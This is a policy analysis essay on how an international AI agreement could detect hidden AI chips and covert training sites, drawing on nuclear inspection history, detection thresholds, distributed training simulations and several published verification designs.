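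Analysts accepted the photographs of the Syrian reactor only after matching them to the building in detail. When evidence didn't match Curveball's account, analysts explained the mismatch away. Before checking a tip, a verifier should decide which observations would count against it. Otherwise a determined analyst can treat any missing evidence as a sign of good concealment.

Curveball also shows a danger in offering asylum to people who report on their governments, as Baker and colleagues propose for AI. Someone who already wants to leave their country has a strong reason to make up something to report.

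### The order of the sources

The delays below run from the start of the work to when foreign governments had specific knowledge of it. Most dates are approximate.

| Programme | Delay | Earliest important clue | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | 9 years | Defector | Surprise inspection and Iraq's admission |
| Biopreparat | 15 years | Defector | Further defection and Russia's admission |
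| Natanz | 1 to 2 years | Disputed: satellite images and purchases, or an informant | Inspection |
| Fordow | At most about 3 years | Undisclosed intelligence | Iran's letter and inspection |
| Al Kibar | 6 years | Contacts with North Korea | Photographs from inside |

Satellite images were not clearly the first clue in any of the five cases, though they may have been at Natanz or Fordow. More often, analysts already had pictures of the site, or could easily get them, but needed information from another source to know where to look or what the pictures showed.

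This pattern is tentative because it rests on only five cases, and because intelligence agencies publish satellite pictures much more readily than they name informants. Unnamed informants may deserve some of the credit that now goes to images and purchase records.

Most of the human sources were also not whistleblowers in the modern sense. Two were defectors who reached safety before they talked, and the Syrian photographs apparently came from espionage. An exile group publicised Natanz, but probably did not discover it.

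International inspectors were rarely the first to find a hidden nuclear site. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated sites that proved to be secret nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason for the investigations in Syria, Iran and North Korea, while in Iraq, inspectors could draw on the special powers they had after the war. Inspectors were still essential for turning one government's suspicion into a finding that other countries would accept.

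### What carries over to AI chips

Hidden AI training would be harder to prove afterwards than secret uranium work. Uranium work scatters long-lasting particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. In 2024, 17 years after the bombing, the IAEA took samples at three Syrian sites linked to the reactor and found traces of processed uranium at one of them, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Once an operator has removed the chips and wiped the storage, the empty building holds no trace of what the chips computed.

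Verifiers would also have less time to find hidden AI training. Even the quickest of these discoveries took about a year, while xAI converted its Memphis factory into a data center in four months, and a large training run can take less time than that. A verifier as slow as the Americans were at Natanz could arrive after the model was finished and copied elsewhere.

Power is a more useful clue for the verifier. A large data centre needs a great deal of the supply and cooling equipment that analysts could not see at Al Kibar, though below some size a site would need too little for this to help. Tarmiya is the better precedent, because its electrical supply gave inspectors their first good reason to doubt Iraq's story. But they noticed it on the ground and still needed a defector to explain it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly expect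 satellites and spies to reveal the broad shape of a state's computing and power infrastructure, but not reliably what it computes.

Advanced chip production is easier to monitor than uranium production because only a few factories make the chips, whereas many countries mine uranium and Iraq produced some of its own as a by-product of fertiliser. Baker describes how inspectors could put counters on the machines in chip factories, track purchases of materials and watch the exits. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly monitored each other's missile plants, each with about 30 monitors living beside the other's gates. Chips are much easier to carry past a guard than missiles, so the counters inside the factory would matter more than the checks at the exits.

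Compulsory declarations also help, even when states lie in them, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation therapy rooms. The purpose stated in the shipping documents was acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the reactor was destroyed. A data centre operator who invented a use for 10,000 chips would have to make the story fit the purchase records, the power bills and the staff list.

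According to Baker, no state is known to have taken a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under IAEA inspection, but seven members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still pursued weapons. The most advanced of these programmes relied on secret sites. Good controls on declared data centres would probably likewise drive cheats to undeclared ones.

The discovery in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that lets the IAEA visit nearly any location at short notice. Baker concludes that governments should set up a limited system for AI early and expand it when the political will exists, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. This is sensible, but the nuclear reform took six years. The record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months, and if that continued, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

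The stronger system has a good record so far but has faced few tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a nuclear weapons programme under the protocol, and it denies having done so. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites there, and other governments had told them about at least some of those sites.

### Programmes missing from the record

All five programmes are known because someone exposed them. The table therefore leaves out any programme that is still secret, so the true average delay could be much longer.

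Baker gives two reasons to think that few large nuclear secrets remain. States want nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know about the weapons, and new governments often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a state that had secretly trained a powerful model could use it for research or hacking without announcing it.

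Evidence that has emerged since Baker wrote supports the second reason, but also shows how long a secret can last. In July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about a site the agency had not known about. Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach boxes of uranium metal, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the uranium weighed about 73 tonnes, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. Syria had also hidden a plant for making the fuel.

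Finding one building did not reveal the whole nuclear programme in either Syria or Iran. Foreign governments and inspectors had studied Syria's programme for 19 years and knew that a reactor needs fuel. Iran's nuclear archive, which Israeli agents stole in 2018, appears to have contained new information about the intent, scope and progress of its past weapons work, according to the Wisconsin Project (2021).

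Seventy-three tonnes of uranium metal would form a solid block of less than four cubic metres and give off almost no heat. Stored AI chips would take up more room, but they would draw no power and send no signals until someone plugged them in.

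## How small a hidden data centre can be before it is missed

A verifier who has lost track of hidden chips gets another chance to find them when their owner starts training a model on them. The odds of finding them depend on how many are running in one place. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten try to estimate how small a data centre must be for each detection method to miss it. Earlier proposals mostly listed the methods without addressing this limit.

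### The part with no fallback

The paper, published in July 2026, divides enforcement into three problems. Inspectors have to prevent forbidden work on the chips they monitor, make sure newly made chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is computing, they can cut its power, and if they cannot track new chips, governments can halt the few factories that make them. Both fallbacks are drastic, but neither depends much on how many chips a violation takes. The search for undeclared chips has no such fallback, and it gets harder as violations take fewer chips, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are far more buildings it could be confused with.

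The engineering argument is convincing, but the paper leaves out law, commerce and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government that keeps inspectors out of its chip factories removes one of the fallbacks. If new chips were under control, though, the search would only have to succeed once, at the start of the agreement, because no more chips could reach hidden sites afterwards.

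### What gives a site away at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents and ask what would distinguish each from the buildings around it. From above, the main sign is the cooling equipment, which Epoch AI also uses to estimate a site's power.

Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 is no bigger than a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

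Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. But these pictures still show only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to aircraft.

In electricity records, a data centre stands out from most commercial buildings because it draws nearly the same power day and night. A 10-megawatt site, the paper's figure for 10,000 H100s, would be one of an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size or larger worldwide. Its power use would also resemble that of smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. American officials have identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States. A 100-kilowatt site would be one of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and would also resemble millions of businesses with freezers or other equipment that runs all night.

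The paper's ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide are as follows.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nothing from the inspected state |
| Aircraft | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Help from power companies |
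| People and documents | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Varies |

If the owner hides the site, satellites, aircraft and electricity records all work only partly at 100,000 and fail at 10,000.

People and documents remain the best way to find small data centres, though they too become less useful as sites get smaller, since a small site employs fewer people and attracts less attention. The paper also mentions sensors that pick up vibration and noise from cooling equipment. These have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but cannot be used to search a whole country.

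### How solid the figure of 10,000 is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in a summary of their paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, that governments could probably enforce a pause in AI development as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The figure rests largely on one program, which the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, but there were only four of those, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could be anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that they depend on a single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

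A perfect score on large sites also doesn't account for false alarms, and the paper gives no rate for them. If a country had a million candidate buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings.

Epoch AI, which looks for real data centres, is less optimistic. 404 Media quotes its warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, which is more likely for those below 100 megawatts, ten times Clymer's limit. Both can be right, because recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than knowing which picture to look at. A government would search harder than Epoch AI does, and with better satellites. Still, the 10,000 figure is better read as what imagery might achieve in good conditions than as what a verifier could count on today.

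### The same megawatts hold more computing each year

The paper converts 10,000 H100s into 10 megawatts, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. Colossus 1 in Memphis has 1.5 kilowatts of capacity per chip, including switches, cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 10,000 H100s draw 15 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt site holds only about 6,700 of them. A verifier could therefore find sites with somewhat fewer chips than the paper suggests.

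Newer chips give the advantage to those hiding a data centre, because they use less energy for each operation. A B200 draws more power than an H100, but 4,000 B200s can do the work of 10,000 H100s with about 40 per cent less power.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Its computing capacity would grow about four and a half times with about two-thirds more power.

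| Chips | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents in 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1.5 kilowatts | 1.5 | 15 MW | 6,700 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 1.19 | 12 MW | 8,400 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 0.85 | 8.5 MW | 11,800 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 | 4.4 MW | 22,900 |

(The figures for Omaha and Colossus 2 leave out cooling, so they flatter the newer chips a little.)

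If a verifier could find every 10-megawatt site but nothing smaller, a site that escaped detection could therefore hold more than three times as much computing capacity with Google's 2028 chips as with H100s. This applies only if new chips keep reaching hidden sites. If an agreement cut off the supply, the owner of a hidden site would have only the chips it started with, and these would keep drawing the same power while chips elsewhere became more efficient.

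### What a site below the limit can still do

A hidden site's size matters less than how much it can compute before someone finds it, because a small site can make up for its size by running longer. The times below assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
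| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The usefulness of satellites depends heavily on where a treaty sets its cap. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a violator who wants to finish within a year needs about 8,000 H100s, which is near the limit of what satellites might find. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest in the proposed treaties, 100 H100s are enough, and satellites will not find them. A strict cap is useful because it leaves a margin for better algorithms, but a government that adopts one has to rely on chip records and people to enforce it.

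Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a hidden data centre needs. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the compute needed to train a model of a given quality currently falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 1,000 in about two years. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow this to a factor of 1.5 a year, so the same tenfold reduction would take nearly six years. Slowing research would therefore do a lot to keep satellites useful for finding hidden data centres.

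### Concealed sites between 10,000 and 100,000

The paper's other main result is that verifiers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them. There is much less evidence for this result. Nobody has publicly tested detection methods against a concealed AI site of that size, and Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the subjects that need more research.

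Koopmanschap and Barten can calculate a ceiling on the size of a hidden site only from chip records. They expect that further work would trace most of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, so no hidden site could have more than that. Their lower ceiling of 100,000 chips, a tenth as many, rests on their judgement that a site of that size would be difficult to conceal. This is plausible, since it would draw 150 megawatts, half as much as Colossus 1.

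"Cannot be ruled out" is also a weak statement, because it is true whether the chance of missing such a site is 5 per cent or 60 per cent. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty would want to know the actual chance.

Enough chips for such a site exist outside official channels. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China, 290,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, would fill nearly three sites of 100,000 each.

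### Half a million hidden chips in "Plan A"

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has tried to put probabilities on a hidden project. In July 2026 the group published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to locate all existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit.

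The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises its estimates in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records lead to many of the others. If China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

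The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States carries out its side competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. In one branch of the scenario, China is hiding about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That is 0.25 per cent of the world's 200 million, towards the low end of the range. The supplement's median estimate at publication was 1.5 million, without allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later.

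These amounts are larger than those at the sites Koopmanschap and Barten worry about, but the two estimates are compatible because half a million H100-equivalents could be spread over 50 sites of 10,000. If the chips were as efficient as those Google expects to have in 2028, the 50 sites together would need about 220 megawatts.

In the scenario, the hidden project's 500,000 H100-equivalents are a quarter of one per cent of the world's compute. The AI Futures Project relies on how small this share is. About half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so the hidden project has 200 times less than the open ones and falls steadily behind. This reasoning works if the danger is that a cheat overtakes everyone else, but less well if a particular kind of model is dangerous regardless of who else has one. At the H100's usual rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 operations,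 the highest cap in any of the proposed treaties, in about two months.

The scenario's best-known probability is the team's estimate that a covert project has a less than 10 per cent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to succeed, according to a passage quoted on the blog of the AI Futures Project. The chance of detection could still be well below 90 per cent, because the estimate also counts projects that stay hidden but progress too slowly. If a hidden project had only a 20 per cent chance of progressing fast enough, it could have nearly a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden and the combined figure would still be below 10 per cent. Members of the team think someone would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but they are less sure of this than of its slow progress, and their intuitions differed while they were writing.

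The team had argued that a covert project was too unlikely to succeed to be worth attempting. A reader of the blog objected that China might cheat without expecting to win, since signing the agreement would slow the Americans down and a covert project would then be a bonus. This is a good objection, though it leaves out what China would lose if it were caught. The 10 per cent figure is an estimate of the project's chance of success. Because China might cheat even at those odds, a verifier needs to know instead how likely a violation is to go unnoticed, whether or not the violator gains the lead.

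Other critics worry that researchers will discover a much more efficient way to train AI. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the plan would let people keep publishing such discoveries, so dangerous AI might eventually run on modest hardware. Another pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could probably build bigger secret projects than any outsider, and that if both knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

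The team replies that the plan does try to slow the discovery of new methods and lets AI improve mainly through more compute, which a hidden project cannot copy. But the scenario also makes research open to everyone, and by its own account any covert project would get a new approach immediately. The difficulty of detection would then depend on how much the approach improved efficiency. If it made training 100 times more efficient, 5,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be as useful as 500,000 were before, and would fit in a site that satellites can easily miss.

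### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also spread training across smaller sites instead of using a large one. The chips in a training run normally exchange their adjustments to the model over connections thousands of times faster than a home internet line. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine results with the others only occasionally. The largest published model trained this way, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the strictest proposed cap.

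Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how many small sites a hidden training run would need. It assumes that no site has more computing power than 16 H100s, that the sites have ordinary internet connections, and that training lasts up to two years. In the simulation, two such sites, with hardware costing about $1.6 million, are enough to pass 10^24 operations. For 10^25, 34 sites are enough, at about $31 million, and for 10^26, about 4,700 sites are enough, at about $3.8 billion.

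The results are most reliable for the smallest simulated runs, because published experiments come close to that scale. The efficiency formulas come from models with at most 16 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and at most 16 copies, and the largest simulated runs far exceed both figures. Rahman expects the basic finding to hold but considers the exact values very uncertain above 10^26.

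Splitting up a large training run also wastes much of its computation. The run that passes 10^26 operations would break the rule at a cost of 3.8 billion dollars, but according to the simulator, the model would be only as good as one trained with about a fifth as many operations (2 × 10^25) in a single well-designed data centre. A run of 10^24 operations would lose almost nothing. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for treaties with very low caps, but for now its expense and inefficiency make it a smaller one for treaties with high caps.

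The two-year assumption also favours the violator, because each extra month is another in which someone may reveal the project. In six months, the same chips would do only about a quarter of the work, so a developer who feared discovery would need at least four times as many to finish in that time.

### Registering anything larger than 16 H100s

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes one remedy, the institute's draft treaty, which would require owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s so that inspectors could monitor it. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, 16 H100s draw 24 kilowatts. That is less than one six-hundredth of the power draw at which satellites might find a site, so inspectors would need other means to enforce the threshold.

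The draft treated chips that work together over a network as one group, however far apart they were, so it already prohibited training a large model across many small sites. But if inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger, and the inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise.

MIRI therefore added a memory limit in April 2026. Owners must now also register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Memory matters because each site normally has to hold its own copy of the model. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the limit on computing power and still hold a big model. Rahman calculates that the new limit cuts the largest model that fits in an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator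 would then have to train a small model for longer than is efficient, or split a large one between sites, which would reduce its quality.

Few honest owners would notice the change, because research workstations and the standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory, are well below the limit.

The memory limit has a modest benefit. MIRI writes that it would force a violator to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. Rahman's paper gives the same increase in sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 operations, which would raise the total from 31 million dollars to about 46 million. That increase would not deter any state. For a run of 10^24 operations, the limit would not help at all, because the two sites in the simulation already comply with it.

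Having more sites makes other measures more effective, however. Rahman rates the main ones as follows.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
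| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the reasons for them are mostly clear. Monitoring internet traffic is rated low because most traffic is encrypted and the sites could exchange less data than an average American household connection can carry. Slowing everyone's internet would be more effective, but few countries would accept it.

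Inspecting one site may turn up evidence of the others, but inspections cannot replace a tip. The United States and Russia carried out 18 nuclear inspections a year under their last arms treaty. At that pace, inspectors would need about 260 years to visit 4,700 sites, even if they had all the addresses. Rahman also recommends visiting suspected sites at the same time, since some newer training methods keep working when a few sites drop out.

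### Fewer signs at each site, but more sites

Splitting a hidden stock of chips affects satellites, people and records in different ways.

Dividing hidden chips among several sites at first makes it easier for satellites to find at least one. If 100,000 H100s were divided among ten sites, and analysts had an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting each site, they would find at least one 99.9 per cent of the time. This advantage disappears once the sites are too small to stand out, because the overall chance of detection can remain low even with thousands of sites if the chance of spotting each is nearly zero. If the same chips were divided among 6,250 sites of 16 each, the sites would look like ordinary buildings in satellite images.

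A small site needs few staff, so fewer people could report it, but spreading an operation across many sites increases the number of potential whistleblowers. MIRI expects a distributed operation to need tens of thousands of sites and argues that its organisers could never be sure that no technician would report it. Rahman's simulation requires far fewer sites, even for 10^26 operations. If five people knew about each site and each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, a report would be almost certain with 4,700 sites, but the chance would be only 16 per cent with 34.

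Those figures would be much lower in a state with Soviet-style control over its people. Biopreparat had one decisive defector among 30,000 staff. At that rate, the chance of a report would be 54 per cent with 4,700 sites and less than 1 per cent with 34. Even these chances are too high, because that defection took 15 years to happen and the training run would last two. This supports Rahman's low rating of whistleblowers against states more than it supports MIRI's confidence in them. Moving technicians from site to site would reduce the number of people who know, although each would have more to report.

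Splitting training across sites affects chip records the least, because the number of missing chips is the same wherever they are. Distributed training makes the gap in the records larger, since it is less efficient and needs more chips for the same result. But the records have a margin of error, which limits how small a gap they can reveal. The 4,700 sites in the simulation would hold about 75,000 chips, or 0.4 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and a careful registry might reveal a gap of that size. The 34 sites that pass 10^25 operations would hold about 540. The two people in the ALX case allegedly exported three times that number before they were charged.

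## Combining the three under an agreement between the United States and China

Chips may be missing from the records because of theft, bad bookkeeping or a secret training run, and the records alone can't show which. An agreement between the United States and China therefore has to specify what other evidence to collect and how to act on it. Four published designs do this in some detail. They use many of the same tools but differ on which ones a government can depend on.

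### Four designs

Baker and colleagues sort the tools into six layers, each a set of similar methods that, once fully built, could check every part of an agreement without the other layers. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Interviewees may unintentionally reveal a breach by contradicting each other. The human layers need little preparation, but engineers still have to build the technical ones and try to break them before states can trust them.

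The six layers are less independent than the researchers suggest when they call them "largely independent". A state that vets its engineers, watches them and threatens their families weakens all three human layers at once. The technical layers also need outside help with undeclared sites. For example, chips that block forbidden work are useful only after someone has found the factories and replaced or secured the older chips, and the researchers expect that job to rely mostly on people and satellites.

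*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, is more specific. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10^22 and that limit. Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move them to declared facilities. Each country would then update a register of those chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Each country would check the other separately, using its own intelligence services, satellites and informants, and both would promise not to hide anything from these checks.

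The 120 days look optimistic even by MIRI's own estimates. In an appendix to the draft, MIRI expects governments to register groups of 10,000 chips on the first day and groups of 100 by day 100, but the smallest groups only in the second year.

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues pessimistically assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that the treaty has to cover that work. A verification system that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The researchers conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. The states would have to install simple verification devices in data centres and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where tests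 could run on secret material without exposing it. The assumption about small sites is more pessimistic than Rahman's simulation, in which a distributed run of 10^26 operations wasted about four-fifths of its computation.

Under a 2026 proposal in AI Frontiers, which requires no new hardware, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and chip telemetry, and could walk through the data centres and question staff. AI companies already record much of what their employees do, and inspectors could use AI to search those records. This would let them check compliance with quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems designing their successors without supervision.

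The proposal covers undeclared sites in much less detail. One reader objected that inspectors would never see a classified site. Another replied that tracking chips would keep large numbers of chips out of such sites, and that a government could punish a rival for refusing entry to a site it could see. Finding secret projects would then depend almost entirely on the chip records.

| Design | Main evidence | Role of satellite images | New hardware | When it could start |
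|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers, three technical and three human | Supplement | Needed for the technical layers | Human layers soon, technical layers after more research |
| MIRI's draft | Chip register, inspectors, intelligence services and informants | Independent check on large sites | Not needed at first | On signing, with most chips registered within months |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices in data centres and a jointly checked facility | Broad picture of a state's infrastructure | Essential | After about five years of work |
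| AI Frontiers | Inspectors inside AI companies | Extra precaution | None | Once both governments agree |

### Why satellites rank below informants

Baker and colleagues list 15 supplementary methods, including satellite images, financial audits and searches of public information. They included a method in a layer only if it could plausibly counter every trick they could think of. Satellite images fail that test because a state can put a data centre underground, disguise it as another kind of building, or divide it among many small sites. Images also help only in finding undeclared sites, since they cannot show whether a declared site is doing what its owner claims.

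MIRI's draft rates images more highly, as very useful for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help below that. The two rankings mostly measure different things. MIRI judges whether a method helps to find sites, while Baker and colleagues judge whether a state could rely on it against a rival determined to cheat. The second test is better for a treaty. Still, Baker and colleagues' distinction between layers and supplements is a little artificial, because agencies would combine the informants, hacking and intercepted messages in the intelligence layer with satellites. In Syria, the photographs from inside the reactor convinced analysts because they matched the overhead images.

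MIRI's ratings of whistleblowers are more doubtful. The draft rates them very useful for checking another country at every size from 100,000 chips down to 16. Rahman, who works at the same institute, later gave whistleblower programmes a low rating for use against states, and the record of Biopreparat supports him. A government that followed the draft would rely on whistleblowers to find the small sites that satellites miss, in the kind of state where people are least likely to talk.

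### Ten thousand missing chips

To see how the sources would work together, suppose a company has declared 100,000 H100s but secretly moved 10,000 of them to a converted warehouse.

The agreement requires chain-of-custody records, which list who has held each chip, and where, from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors ask to see 50 chips, picked at random by serial number. If a tenth of all the chips are missing, the chance that at least one of the 50 is missing is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 per cent. The inspectors also check that each chip is genuine by having it sign a fresh random number, because the conspirators in the Supermicro case fooled auditors with replicas.

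The company says the missing chips broke and it threw them away. Under MIRI's draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so the company has already broken the rules. But careless disposal is very different from a secret training run. The inspectors now do a full count, which shows how many chips are missing but not where they went.

Ten thousand H100s need about 15 megawatts, so analysts look for buildings that have recently added roughly that much cooling. They find a furniture warehouse with a long row of new chillers. They are lucky to find it, because a 15-megawatt site is close to the smallest that satellites might pick out. But the chillers don't prove that the building holds chips, since the owner may have started storing frozen food.

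Then, at one of the regular meetings between staff and the verifier, a technician describes installing servers in that warehouse. She could be mistaken or have a grudge against her employer, but the month and the number of racks she gives both fit what the inspectors already know. If the chillers had appeared a year before the chips went missing, that would have counted against her story, as the wall in the satellite images should have counted against Curveball's.

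The verifier now has enough evidence to demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. MIRI borrowed the idea from the treaty banning chemical weapons. Inspectors who get in can compare the serial numbers on the servers with their list of missing chips, and the owner would find a match very hard to explain. If the owner keeps the inspectors out, satellites and people nearby can watch for lorries removing the chips, which would fill 1,250 standard servers and be hard to move unnoticed.

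### What it costs to evade one source

A violator who knew about this system would try to defeat each part of it, but most ways of doing so create new evidence. A factory could keep chips out of the custody records by writing off good ones as faulty, but the people who test them would know. Burying the data centre would hide it from satellites but require construction workers, who could report it. Using a few loyal staff would reduce the number of possible informants, but they would have to do all the building and wiring themselves or hire outsiders. This is why Baker and colleagues think even easily evaded methods are worth having.

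Invented figures show when this works. Suppose custody records have a 0.5 chance of exposing a hidden site, satellite images 0.4 and insiders 0.3. If the three succeed or fail independently:

chance of detection = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

Now suppose the violator moves the site underground, which cuts the chance that images reveal it to 0.1. If the extra builders raise the chance that an insider reveals it to 0.5, the total chance of detection is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.78, so the expensive tunnel has achieved almost nothing. But if the army digs the tunnel and nobody new is likely to talk, the chance for insiders stays at 0.3 and the total falls to about 0.69. The benefit of going underground therefore depends largely on whether the state has builders it can trust.

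The assumption of independence is the weak point in the calculation, because the same precautions can defeat several sources at once. Suppose a fifth of hidden sites are so well concealed that all three sources miss them, while each source's overall chance stays the same. Each must then do better on the other four-fifths, with chances of 0.625, 0.5 and 0.375:

chance of detection = 0.8 × (1 − 0.375 × 0.5 × 0.625) = 0.71

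The shared blind spot lowers the total chance of detection only from 0.79 to 0.71, but it also limits the total to 0.8, however many sources with the same blind spot are added. A fourth source with a 0.5 chance would raise the total from 0.79 to about 0.90 if all the sources were independent, but only from 0.71 to 0.76 if they shared the blind spot. A method that caught half of the well-concealed sites and nothing else would raise it from 0.71 to 0.81. Money for verification should therefore go first to methods that work where the others fail.

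The most likely site in that fifth is a military tunnel that soldiers built and run, holding chips that a state set aside before the records began. A member of the team behind the draft guessed, in a piece published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Even 10,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations, a hundred times what the draft allows, in nine and a half months.

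The institute expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, though it knows of no good estimate of how fast. It also wants to ban research into more efficient training, so that the hidden chips would achieve less. That ban would be hard to enforce through chip controls, because early research cited by the institute suggests developers made about two-thirds of recent improvements with less computing power than 16 H100s. The draft would therefore also rely on interviews with researchers and on auditors stationed in companies that used to develop AI.

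### Acting on doubtful evidence

More sources also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the three wrongly indicates a violation in a compliant country in 5 per cent of years, again independently. The verifier can respond to any single alarm or wait until two sources indicate a violation.

| Rule | Chance of catching a hidden site | Chance of suspecting a compliant country in a given year |
|---|---|---|
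| One source is enough | 79 per cent | 14 per cent |
| At least two must agree | 35 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

Acting on a single alarm would mean suspecting an honest country about once every seven years, which is tolerable only if the response is mild. Waiting for two alarms would mean missing most violators.

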